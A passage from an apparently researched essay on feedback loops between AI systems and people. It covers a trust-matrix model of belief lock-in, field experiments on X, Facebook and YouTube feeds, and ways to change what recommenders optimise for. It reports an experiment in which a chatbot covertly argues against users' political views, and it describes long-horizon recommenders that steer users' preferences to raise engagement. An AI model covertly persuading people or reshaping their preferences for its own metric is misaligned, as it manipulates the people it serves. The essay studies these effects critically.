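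Feedback loops can make people more confident in a belief by leading them to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that a river is 3 metres deep, and the chatbot learns this from her and later repeats the figure to her. If she treats the answer as independent confirmation, she becomes more confident without any new evidence. If the chatbot then learns from her increased confidence, the cycle continues.

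In the model, N agents try to estimate an unknown number, such as the river's depth. Every agent takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement in each round. An agent's private belief uses only these measurements, and its confidence, p, grows by the same amount each round. The agent's aggregate belief, b, also includes what it has heard from others, and has its own confidence, q. The updates are:

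new q = new p + W × q

new b × new q = private estimate × new p + W × (b × q)

In words, an agent adds other agents' confidence to its own, discounted by how much it trusts them, and then averages all the estimates according to confidence. W is the trust matrix, a table of how much each agent trusts each of the others. A value of 0 means that an agent ignores another, 1 means full trust, and 0.1 means that it divides the other's stated confidence by ten. With one AI and three users who don't talk to one another, the table looks like this:

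| | trusts the AI | trusts user 1 | trusts user 2 | trusts user 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ | λ₁ |
| User 1 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User 2 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User 3 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here λ₁ is how strongly the AI learns from each user, and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the AI.

The result depends on the spectral radius of W, the long-run factor by which confidence grows each round as agents keep passing it around. If the spectral radius is below 1, every agent's aggregate belief converges to the truth with probability 1. If it is above 1, at least one agent's aggregate belief has zero probability of converging to the truth, and if W is also invertible, this holds for every agent. The theorem as printed uses the symbol for private beliefs, but the proof is about aggregate beliefs. Private beliefs always approach the truth because they are averages of independent measurements.

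For one AI and N − 1 users, the spectral radius is the square root of (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂. Everyone therefore locks in to a wrong value if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With N = 101, there are 100 users. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.09, the product (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 100 × 0.0081 = 0.81, and beliefs converge to the truth. If both are 0.11, the product is 1.21 and they don't. Only the product matters, so an AI that learns weakly from each user (0.02) can still cause lock-in if users trust it a lot (0.6), since 100 × 0.012 = 1.2.

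Above the threshold, new evidence arrives too slowly to correct the group's beliefs. When both trust values are 0.11, the spectral radius is 1.1, so confidence eventually grows by about 10% per round. Over 100 rounds, growth at that rate would multiply confidence by nearly 14,000, while the evidence from measurements would be only 100 times what it was after the first round, so new measurements end up with almost no weight.

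However, the theorem is weaker than the phrase "false belief" suggests. It proves only that the group won't converge to exactly the right number, and sets no minimum size for the error. A group that became certain a 3-metre river was 3.01 metres deep would count as locked in. Qiu and colleagues add that the threshold isn't automatically easier to cross in huge groups, because people trust each member of a larger group less.

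### Simulated arguments and real chats

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with language models. They had 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano hold opinions on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round the copies consulted an "authority", another copy of the model, which formed its view by reading theirs. On all four topics, the opinions started out varied but ended up clustered near one end of the scale.

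The simulation's instructions probably encouraged consensus. They described the authority to the agents as an expert, limited opinions to fewer than ten words, and required an unambiguous stance. The authority was also instructed to choose from the group's existing opinions, and nobody received new evidence. The simulation shows that such a loop can produce consensus, but it provides little evidence of how easily real people would reach one.

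The real-world data came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts that people mentioned and measured how closely related those concepts were. Their main measure covered concepts about morality, politics or religion.

The diversity of these concepts declined over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers included concepts of every kind, diversity fell for both models. Diversity also tended to fall as heavy users chatted more and to rise among lighter users, perhaps because newcomers were still discovering what the chatbot could do.

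The drops that followed new GPT versions are stronger evidence. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes for which there was data. But when the researchers followed heavy users individually and controlled for other differences, the effect was statistically significant on only two of six measures, not including the main one. They describe the evidence as early-stage and aren't certain what caused the drops. The data also covers what people asked about, which can become less varied without anyone's beliefs changing.

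### What carries over from chatbots to feeds

Recommenders and their users can both double-count evidence. A recommender that trains on clicks treats them as evidence of what people want, even if people clicked mainly because it put those posts at the top. Users can make a similar mistake if they see an opinion all over their feed and conclude that most people hold it.

The lock-in threshold applies less well to personalised feeds, because the chatbot in the model gives everyone the same answer and so connects all the users. A fully personalised feed that learned from only one person would correspond to N = 2. The condition would then be λ₁ × λ₂ > 1, which means that the person or the system would have to trust the other more than its own evidence. That is a far stricter condition than two trust values just above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues are right that personalisation can replace a collective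 echo chamber with many individual ones without removing the risk, but in their own model lock-in is much harder to reach in each individual chamber.

Real recommenders fall in between. They show each person something different, but they usually learn from everyone, since they predict one user's tastes partly from similar users' behaviour. A feed also shows posts, which people may dislike, misunderstand or argue with, rather than a belief with a stated level of confidence.

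### Forces that the models leave out

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues studied users whose interest in an item rises when they click on it and falls when they don't. Under these conditions, interests become extreme even if the recommender chooses items at random, though much more slowly. A recommender that knows the user's interests perfectly speeds up the process, so better predictions can make narrowing worse. To be sure of preventing it, the recommender must show each item only a limited number of times, which requires adding enough new items for the total to grow at least in proportion to time.

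Social media platforms seem to meet this condition easily, because people post constantly and X filters out posts a user has already seen. But the "items" in this argument can also be whole categories, so a thousand new posts won't help Alice if they are all blue.

Life away from the feed could stop the runaway growth. *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems* (2021) shows that some kinds of random noise in a person's interests prevent the loop even when the set of items is fixed. Alice's example can show how a steady outside influence could work. If conversations, school and work reduce both of her scores by 10% in every round, her dislike of green fades to nothing and her blue score settles at about 1.0, with blue filling 88% of the feed. If they reduce the scores by 40%, both preferences fade and the feed returns to an even split. But in a town where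 everyone prefers blue, offline life would strengthen the loop.

People also influence one another online. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) models a network of such users with a recommender that is rewarded for matching their opinions and penalised for polarisation, among other things. The balance between these rewards and penalties determines whether the model guarantees stable opinions or allows unstable ones.

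*Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) models people who enjoy an item less after recent exposure and regain interest in it later. If several items are equally enjoyable, the best strategy is to rotate them, so even a recommender that optimizes only for engagement has a reason to offer variety. Boredom probably protects tastes from narrowing better than it protects beliefs. People tire of a song after hearing it fifty times, but they can see the same political view repeated many times without tiring of it, especially if each post supports it with a new story.

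Qiu and colleagues leave open how their loop would interact with fact-checking, the force most relevant to false beliefs. Their equations suggest that fact-checking that only gave everyone more accurate measurements would make the final error smaller but wouldn't move the threshold, because confidence would still grow faster than evidence. Fact-checking that made people trust the AI less could move it. With 100 users and both trust values at 0.11, lowering the users' trust to 0.09 reduces the product from 1.21 to 0.99, just enough for beliefs to converge to the truth.

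## What field experiments show about lasting effects

The models above assume that changes in people carry over from one round of recommendations to the next. If people instead return to their old views soon after a feed changes, fixing a bad feed undoes its harm. Researchers can test the assumption in field experiments, by changing the everyday feeds of randomly chosen people and comparing them with people whose feeds stayed the same.

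### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The most direct evidence comes from a seven-week experiment on X, described in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran it in the summer of 2023 with 4,965 active users in the United States, without X's cooperation. Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic "For You" feed, which was already the default, and 24% used the chronological "Following" feed.

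The researchers randomly assigned each person to the chronological or the algorithmic feed and paid them to stay on it. This let them test separately the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off. Among the 1,206 people who had started on the chronological feed, 580 switched to the algorithmic feed and 626 stayed. Among the 3,759 who had started on the algorithmic feed, 1,841 switched to the chronological feed and 1,918 stayed. A survey at the end asked everyone about policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. The results below are raw averages.

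| After seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority given to issues that matter to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Consider the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

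Switching the algorithm on made people's answers more conservative. It raised the priority they gave to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime by 4.7 percentage points. On an index that combined all the policy and news questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

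Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The index moved by 0.017 standard deviations, a statistically insignificant change that was, if anything, in the conservative direction. Three times as many people took part in this half of the experiment, so the researchers would almost certainly have seen it if switching off had reversed the 0.12 shift.

The algorithm seems to have influenced people's views on the issues of that summer, but neither change had a detectable effect on which party they identified with or on affective polarisation (dislike of the other side).

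### Why the effect might outlast the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in the accounts people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. Conservative posts were 20% more common and liberal posts 3% more common.

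People who switched the algorithm on began to follow some of the conservative activists it had shown them. Followed accounts keep appearing in the chronological feed until the user unfollows them. At the end of the experiment, the researchers checked participants' chronological feeds, whichever feed they had been using. Conservative accounts supplied roughly 24% of the posts for people who had switched the algorithm on, compared with 15% for people who had never switched, a difference of 9 percentage points. Going back to the chronological feed would therefore not have restored what people who switched used to see.

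The same process could explain why switching off the algorithmic feed had no effect. Long-time users had already followed the accounts it promoted, and they kept following them during the experiment.

### Hysteresis

A system shows hysteresis if its state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. An iron nail stroked with a magnet, for example, stays magnetic after the magnet is removed. On X, a user's list of followed accounts would preserve the effect of past feed settings in a similar way. Two people who both use the chronological feed today can see different political content because one of them once spent seven weeks on the algorithmic feed.

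Without hysteresis, changing the ranking would be enough to undo a feed's effects on people's opinions. If there is hysteresis, laws that give users a right to switch ranking off would do more for new users than for people who have used the ranked feed for years. Those people might need a further step, such as a prompt to review the accounts they follow, though Gauthier and colleagues did not test one.

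If researchers switch a feed off and opinions stay the same, they can conclude that the feed was not needed to maintain those opinions. Because of hysteresis, it may still have helped create them.

Hysteresis is much weaker than lock-in, however. Heating the nail removes its magnetism, and unfollowing an account takes a few seconds.

### Where the X result could be wrong

The evidence for hysteresis on X is indirect, because nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. Gauthier and colleagues infer persistence by comparing people who started on the chronological feed with people who started on the default algorithmic feed. Those on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were slightly older, more often white and more often college-educated. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics did not remove the difference between the effects of switching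 the algorithm on and switching it off. But the groups may differ in ways the survey didn't measure. For example, people who choose their own feed may want more control over what they see and may react more strongly when they lose it.

The raw figures fit the persistence explanation fairly well. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on gave much the same answers as people who had used it all along. We would expect this if the algorithm had already influenced the long-standing users and had little further effect on them. But the two groups were not formed at random, so the match could be a coincidence.

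A more basic problem is that few people started on the chronological feed. The confidence interval for the main effect is wide, and the true shift could be anywhere from a third of the estimate to nearly twice the estimate. The evidence for the mechanism is weaker still, because the researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of these people. The difference of 3.7 percentage points in the share following at least one conservative account amounts to about ten people. That difference is also smaller than the change in views of Zelensky, so new follows may not explain the whole shift in opinion, although people who already followed one conservative account may have added others.

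About a fifth of participants dropped out before the final survey. This would bias the results if, say, liberals who disliked the algorithmic feed were especially likely to leave. Dropout was almost identical on the two feeds (21.9% on the chronological and 21.7% on the algorithmic), though slightly higher among people who had to change feeds. The researchers also calculated Lee bounds, which show how far an estimate could move if the people who left were those whose absence would distort it most. They concluded that dropout does not explain their findings.

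The experiment also covers only one platform in one country during one summer, and X has changed its ranking repeatedly since 2023. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm promoted whatever was engaging, which in that setting happened to be conservative. In another country, the same kind of ranking might favour the left. For lock-in, the political direction of the effect matters less than whether it lasts, and nobody has yet shown that it lasts elsewhere.

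### The Meta experiments of 2020

Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election, had suggested that feeds have little effect on political attitudes. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random sample of consenting users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content there. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes did not measurably change.

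*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a more direct test of the filter bubble. The researchers reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for a randomly chosen part of a sample of 23,377 Facebook users. This had no measurable effect on affective polarisation, how extreme people's views were or their belief in false claims. Another experiment in the series reduced the number of reshared posts and did not change attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's interview with Andrew Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*.

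Garcia (2023) concludes in a commentary on the Meta studies, *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, that they show the limits of changing feeds to reduce polarisation. That is a fair reading, and it counts against Lamerton's hope that recommenders are a good place to intervene regardless of what caused the problem. It does not settle whether feeds had influenced people before 2020.

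### Can both results be right?

Gauthier and colleagues argue that they can. The Meta experiments changed the feeds of people who were already using a ranked feed, much like the half of the X experiment in which there was no effect. If Facebook's ranking had influenced whom people followed and what they thought before 2020, those effects could have persisted after the change. Experiments in which people leave a platform offer some support, because leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which quitting Facebook reduced political polarisation. In another, during the 2020 election, quitting Facebook and Instagram appeared to reduce support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance.

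This explanation works less well for the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues. They reduced posts from like-minded sources that people had chosen to follow, which should be the content that keeps opinions in place, but attitudes did not change. A cut of a third may have been too small, or like-minded posts may never have had much influence. Opinions may also persist without support from the feed once people have formed them. That would be more worrying for lock-in, because even removing all the accounts someone follows would not bring their old opinions back.

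Some of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. X's algorithm had no detectable effect on partisanship or affective polarisation, as in the Meta results, but it did affect views on current events. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that such views may change faster than deeper political identities. Those identities may take much longer to shift than an experiment lasting several weeks.

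The type of content may matter too. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day trial on X in which ranking hostile posts higher or lower changed feelings towards the other party by two points out of 100. Commenting on the trial, an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain said that changing the ideological mix of a feed often has little effect, whereas targeting hostility has a measurable one.

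### The YouTube experiments

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 participants in the United States. In the first three, people watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose their next video from four recommendations. They could watch up to five videos and spent an average of 23 minutes on the site.

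The researchers randomly varied the recommendations. In the balanced version, two of the four recommended videos took the same side as the one the person had just watched and two took the opposite side. In the slanted version, three took the same side and one took the opposite side. The videos and the links between them came from YouTube, but the slanted version was more one-sided than YouTube's own recommendations. Participants answered questions about the policy a week before watching the videos and again right after. The researchers combined each person's answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

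The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with balanced recommendations, they raised the liberal share of videos chosen by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. Attitudes barely changed. After statistical corrections, only two effects on attitudes remained significant, both from one of the two minimum-wage experiments: a conservative shift of 0.03 among conservatives and one of 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. The three experiments were large enough to reliably detect effects of between 0.02 and 0.04, so they would probably have detected a big change.

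The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that recommendations become steadily more extreme and make viewers more extreme too. People watched a fixed series of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increase had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

One result resembles hysteresis on a very small scale. Among moderates who got slanted recommendations, those who began with a conservative video later chose far fewer liberal videos than those who began with a liberal one. With balanced recommendations, the opening video had no detectable effect on later choices. The design partly guarantees the effect under slanted recommendations, since they always offered more of what the person had just watched. Still, the result shows that a ranking rule can determine whether an accidental first choice continues to affect later ones.

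A user's past viewing may not affect YouTube's recommendations for long. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which automated accounts with a history of extremist viewing switched to moderate videos, and their recommendations soon stopped reflecting that history. Subscriptions last longer, and another study they cite found that people who watch extremist channels tend to subscribe to them. Gauthier and colleagues similarly suspect that on X, the algorithm's influence persists through the accounts a user follows.

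The YouTube experiments can't show whether attitudes change over time, because they measured attitudes immediately after a single session. They also did not personalise recommendations to people's viewing histories. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from months or years of viewing, or effects on a small group of especially susceptible people. Their results are strong evidence against rapid mass radicalisation, but a 23-minute session could miss a slow loop like the one in Alice's story.

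### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argues

Weeks of chatbot use might have a larger effect than weeks of using a feed, because a chatbot can answer a person's objections. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

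Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. How directly people engage with an argument can therefore matter far more than how many weeks they are exposed to it.

The shift on X was about three and a half times as large as the shift from the covert chatbot and a third as large as the shift from the open conversation. The comparison is rough, because the X experiment measured a broad set of political opinions and the chatbot experiment measured opinions on a single economic policy. Exposure probably differed too, since about half the posts in X's algorithmic feed were political, whereas people may seldom have raised the economic policy with their chatbot.

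Much of the large effect of an open conversation can fade within a month. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that 36% to 42% of a persuasive chatbot's effect remained a month later. David Rand, a Cornell professor who worked on similar experiments, reported that about half the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. Rand says in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that evidence of any effect a month later is "comparatively rare" in social science.

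### From weeks to decades

Researchers can learn very little about the long run from a single follow-up. If 40% of an effect remains after one month, it could keep shrinking by 60% a month, leaving less than a thousandth of the original effect after eight months, or the remaining 40% could be permanent. Only the permanent effect would contribute to lock-in.

Assuming that an effect will keep growing is just as risky. If X's algorithm shifted people by 0.12 standard deviations every seven weeks, they would move by almost 0.9 standard deviations in a year and 9 in a decade, which is absurd. The effect must level off, and it may do so within weeks, as the similarity between people who switched the algorithm on and its long-standing users suggests. A small shift that levels off but never fades could still matter in a close election, but it would be nothing like the runaway growth in the model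 by Kalimeris and colleagues.

These experiments also compare people who live in the same society, so they can miss effects that reach everyone. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, told Science Media Centre Spain that about 21% of American adults say they use X, but that journalists and politicians bring what happens there into the news and parliamentary debates. If X's ranking changes what newspapers cover, it affects people on both feeds, so comparing the two groups won't show that effect. The YouTube experiments have a similar gap. Liu and colleagues kept the set of available videos largely fixed, so creators could not adapt to the ranking.

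The X experiment's participants are a further limitation. They were about 50 on average and already used the platform regularly, so most had formed their political views long before they saw a personalised feed. A value that lasts for generations has to pass to people who grow up with it. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist at the Complutense University of Madrid, pointed out that the experiment provides no information about newcomers to the platform.

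Researchers could test persistence more directly than they have. They could repeat the X experiment, move the people who had switched the algorithm on back to the chronological feed, and survey them a year later. If their opinions matched those of people who had never switched, the effect would have faded and the case for lasting hysteresis would be much weaker. If the difference remained, researchers could ask some of the people who had switched to unfollow the accounts they had added during the experiment, to find out whether the follows or the opinions themselves were sustaining the change.

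## Changing what the ranking optimises for

Field experiments have not established how long a feed's influence lasts. A platform that wanted to limit that influence anyway could start by changing its optimisation target, the quantity its ranking maximises. On most large platforms, this is still mainly predicted engagement. Companies have added survey answers and long-term measures to the target, and researchers have proposed penalising rankings that change what people want.

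### Why platforms rank by predicted engagement

Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, argues that company leaders care most about retention, meaning whether people keep coming back, and would give up a lot of engagement to get it. But a ranking system can't use retention to choose between two posts, because nobody can observe which of several hundred posts brought someone back a month later, whereas a like arrives within seconds. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* describes the same gap between a company's general goal of keeping users entertained and choosing one post for one person.

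Engagement also works well as a proxy for user retention. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Several of these platforms had kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years, and those users spent much less time on the platform and came back less often. On Twitter, they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. The comparison slightly overstates the effect of ranking by engagement, because the normal feeds also used other signals, such as post quality.

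People who have worked at and studied large platforms object in Lawfare that companies look well beyond engagement, since they want their platforms to last. YouTube's history partly supports them. In 2012 it switched from maximising clicks alone to maximising a mix of clicks and viewing time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. Viewing time is still a measure of behaviour, though, and people can spend an hour on something they later wish they had skipped.

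### What engagement misses

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, offers an explanation for the gap between what people engage with and what they want on reflection. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgments and vary less from person to person, so they are easier to predict. A system that learns to predict behaviour will therefore learn more about people's reactions than about their judgment.

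Data from X are consistent with this. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that the "For You" feed promotes posts that clash with users' values. They compared how each person ranked 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, with the values expressed in posts. On a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical), posts from accounts people followed scored 0.30, while the values the algorithm promoted scored −0.15.

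People's own likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, with scores between 0.22 and 0.41, but replies scored only 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats, probably because people often reply to argue. In 2023, X weighted a predicted reply 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, and it still weights replies ten times as heavily. Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop in which people argue with posts they dislike and are then shown more of them. They have not tested this causally, and their figures for personal engagement come from only 149 people.

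A feed full of opponents may be unpleasant, but it could show users some criticism that a more agreeable feed would hide.

### Asking Twitter users what they wanted to see

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied what a feed that users like might contain. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked feed. At the same time, the researchers used Twitter's data interface to fetch the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

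The differences below are in standard deviations. A positive number means that the engagement-ranked feed scored higher than the chronological one.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings towards political opponents | −0.17 |
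| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

Engagement ranking was slightly better than a chronological feed at finding tweets people wanted, but worse at finding political tweets they wanted. The chronological feed reflected the algorithm as well as people's choices, because the algorithm had already influenced whom they followed.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They gave each tweet 1 point if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed, with ties broken at random. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-ranked feed.

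The improvement came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets from political opponents. The new feed had less hostility towards the reader's own group, but about as much towards opponents as before. If a platform ranked this way for years, people might be calmer, but they might also hear fewer objections to what they already believed, which could increase the risk of lock-in.

The experiment can't establish that reducing hostility requires showing more like-minded content, because it had too few tweets to choose from. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in the preprint of the same title, report that on average 2.35 of the ten tweets in each feed appeared in both feeds, which leaves about 18 distinct tweets. Engagement ranking had picked about half of them, so civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility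 in this sample fell sharply without any increase in like-minded content.

Other studies suggest that people don't always choose a closed feed. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged news posts in the order they wanted. Their lists resembled the engagement ranking even less than a random order did, yet contained a similar amount of content from across the political divide. Many said they wanted political variety, although 30% of those interviewed were independents, who may be unusually open to it. Milli and colleagues cite research on Facebook in which ranking by stated preference reduced exposure to people's own racial or religious group. Politics may be different because people prefer their own side even after thinking about it.

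### Putting survey answers into the score

Because platforms can't ask people about every post, they survey a small random sample, train a model to predict each user's answer for each post, and add the prediction to the ranking score. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook uses viewer surveys to rank Reels. Facebook asks some viewers to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. It converts the ratings to yes or no and trains a small model to predict them from the main ranking model's existing predictions. Facebook then uses the predicted probability of a match to give well-matched videos a modest boost and demote poor matches.

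To see how a survey term can help, take the two invented posts from the earlier scoring example and add Post C, a question from a friend. Suppose the user has a 0.04 chance of replying to it, no chance of reposting it and a 0.07 chance of liking it. These give Post C the same engagement score as the provocative Post A. The platform also predicts whether the user would say yes to seeing more posts like each one, and gives that prediction a weight of 1.5:

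| | Engagement score, 2023 weights | Engagement score, 2026 weights | Predicted chance of "yes" | 2023 score plus survey term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A (provocative claim) | 0.575 | 0.235 | 0.3 | 1.025 |
| Post B (helpful explanation) | 0.345 | 0.260 | 0.5 | 1.095 |
| Post C (friend's question) | 0.575 | 0.235 | 0.5 | 1.325 |

For Post A, the last column is 0.575 + 1.5 × 0.3 = 1.025. Cutting the reply weight, as X did, puts the explanation ahead of the provocation but also moves the friend's question down. The survey term separates the two posts that attract replies. Post B overtakes Post A once the survey weight exceeds 1.15, the 0.23 gap in their engagement scores divided by the 0.2 gap in their survey predictions.

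The survey predictions are close together because the answers are hard to predict. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If 40% of answers are "yes", a well-calibrated model with that correlation will give most posts a prediction between 0.3 and 0.5. If the correlation were 0.1, Posts A and B would get about 0.35 and 0.45, and a weight of 1.5 would no longer put B ahead.

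The answers also depend on how the platform asks. Workshop participants found large differences between asking someone whether a post makes them angry and asking whether it would make people angry. They also struggled to get answers other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of people preferred a feed based on an interview about their wishes, and 29% preferred the baseline. A feed based on a structured form had no clear advantage.

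This sensitivity lets companies choose a question that produces the answer they want. According to former employees, Facebook asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Meta researchers have also looked for questions that predict business results. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared three survey questions, each with more than 58,000 responses, and recommended asking people how likely they are to return for similar posts, because that best predicts whether they come back the next day. A company that selects questions this way will learn little about what users want when it conflicts with keeping them on the platform.

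Ranking by what users say interests them may not reduce lock-in risk, even if their answers are accurate. After ten rounds in her feed, Alice would truthfully tell Facebook that blue posts match her interests. Meta reports that its model shows people more niche videos and fewer generally popular ones. This could increase diversity across users while fitting each person's feed more closely to their existing tastes.

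Surveys are harder to manipulate than engagement, because the platform chooses at random whom to ask, so creators can't arrange for their supporters to answer. Creators can chase engagement directly. In 2019, for example, Facebook found that administrators outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular American pages for Christian, African American and Native American audiences, and that their main tactic was copying posts that had already done well. But Meta's model predicts survey answers partly from engagement predictions, so a creator who attracts the right kind of engagement might still raise the predicted answer.

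### What a better target costs the platform

Most platforms earn their money from advertising, so they lose revenue if people scroll less (ProMarket, *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media*, 2025). But ranking less for engagement may reduce revenue only temporarily. Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active overall. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months.

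Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms usually decide whether to launch a change after a one- or two-week experiment. Both of these improvements would have looked like mistakes in a test that short.

Adding survey terms to the ranking can also increase engagement. In a test with more than 10 million users, Meta's interest model raised high survey ratings by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%. Northwestern University (2026) reports that a feed that gave less prominence to extremely frequent posters and toxic content reduced people's exposure to toxicity without making the platform less enjoyable. These changes kept much of the feed intact or suited the company's goals, so the results are weak evidence of what a platform would lose by following people's stated wishes even when that reduced use.

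### Why planning ahead can change people

If short tests favour bad changes, one remedy is to train the recommender on long-term results. Companies including YouTube and Meta have worked on this with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which sequence of actions brings the most total reward.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a side effect of maximising long-term engagement. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because the platform has more content for them or because people with strong tastes engage more, so a recommender can increase engagement by moving people towards them.

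Suppose a man watches six varied videos per session, but would watch ten if he became devoted to one topic. Steering him there takes five sessions, in which he watches only four videos each. A recommender that optimises only for the current session would steer him there only by accident, because he watches two fewer videos in each of those sessions. A recommender that plans ahead loses ten videos in total but gains four in every later session, so it comes out ahead after three more. The system will favour such sequences if it learns in training that they lead to more viewing, even if nobody intends this.

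Retention has the same ambiguity as long-term engagement, since people may return either because the feed has got better at meeting their tastes or because it has changed their tastes to ones that are easier to meet. Asking people later whether they are satisfied doesn't resolve this, because someone whose tastes have narrowed to fit the feed may also be satisfied. General satisfaction is also a poor guide in practice. When Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 to favour "meaningful social interactions", the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction rose by only 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being.

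Optimising a recommender only for the user's next reaction removes the reward for steering users, but does not stop it from steering them. Alice's recommender was optimised this way, and her feed still ended up 95% blue.

### A penalty for preference shift

Carroll and colleagues propose to measure preference shifts and penalise them, an idea first presented in *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021). Let x_t be the item that a user chooses at time t and u_t the user's preferences at that time. Both are lists of numbers, and combining them as in the model by Kalimeris and colleagues gives the item's value to the user, x_t · u_t. Let u_t^safe be the preferences the user would have had after a change that the designers trust. The distance between the two is:

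D = expected sum over time of (x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe)

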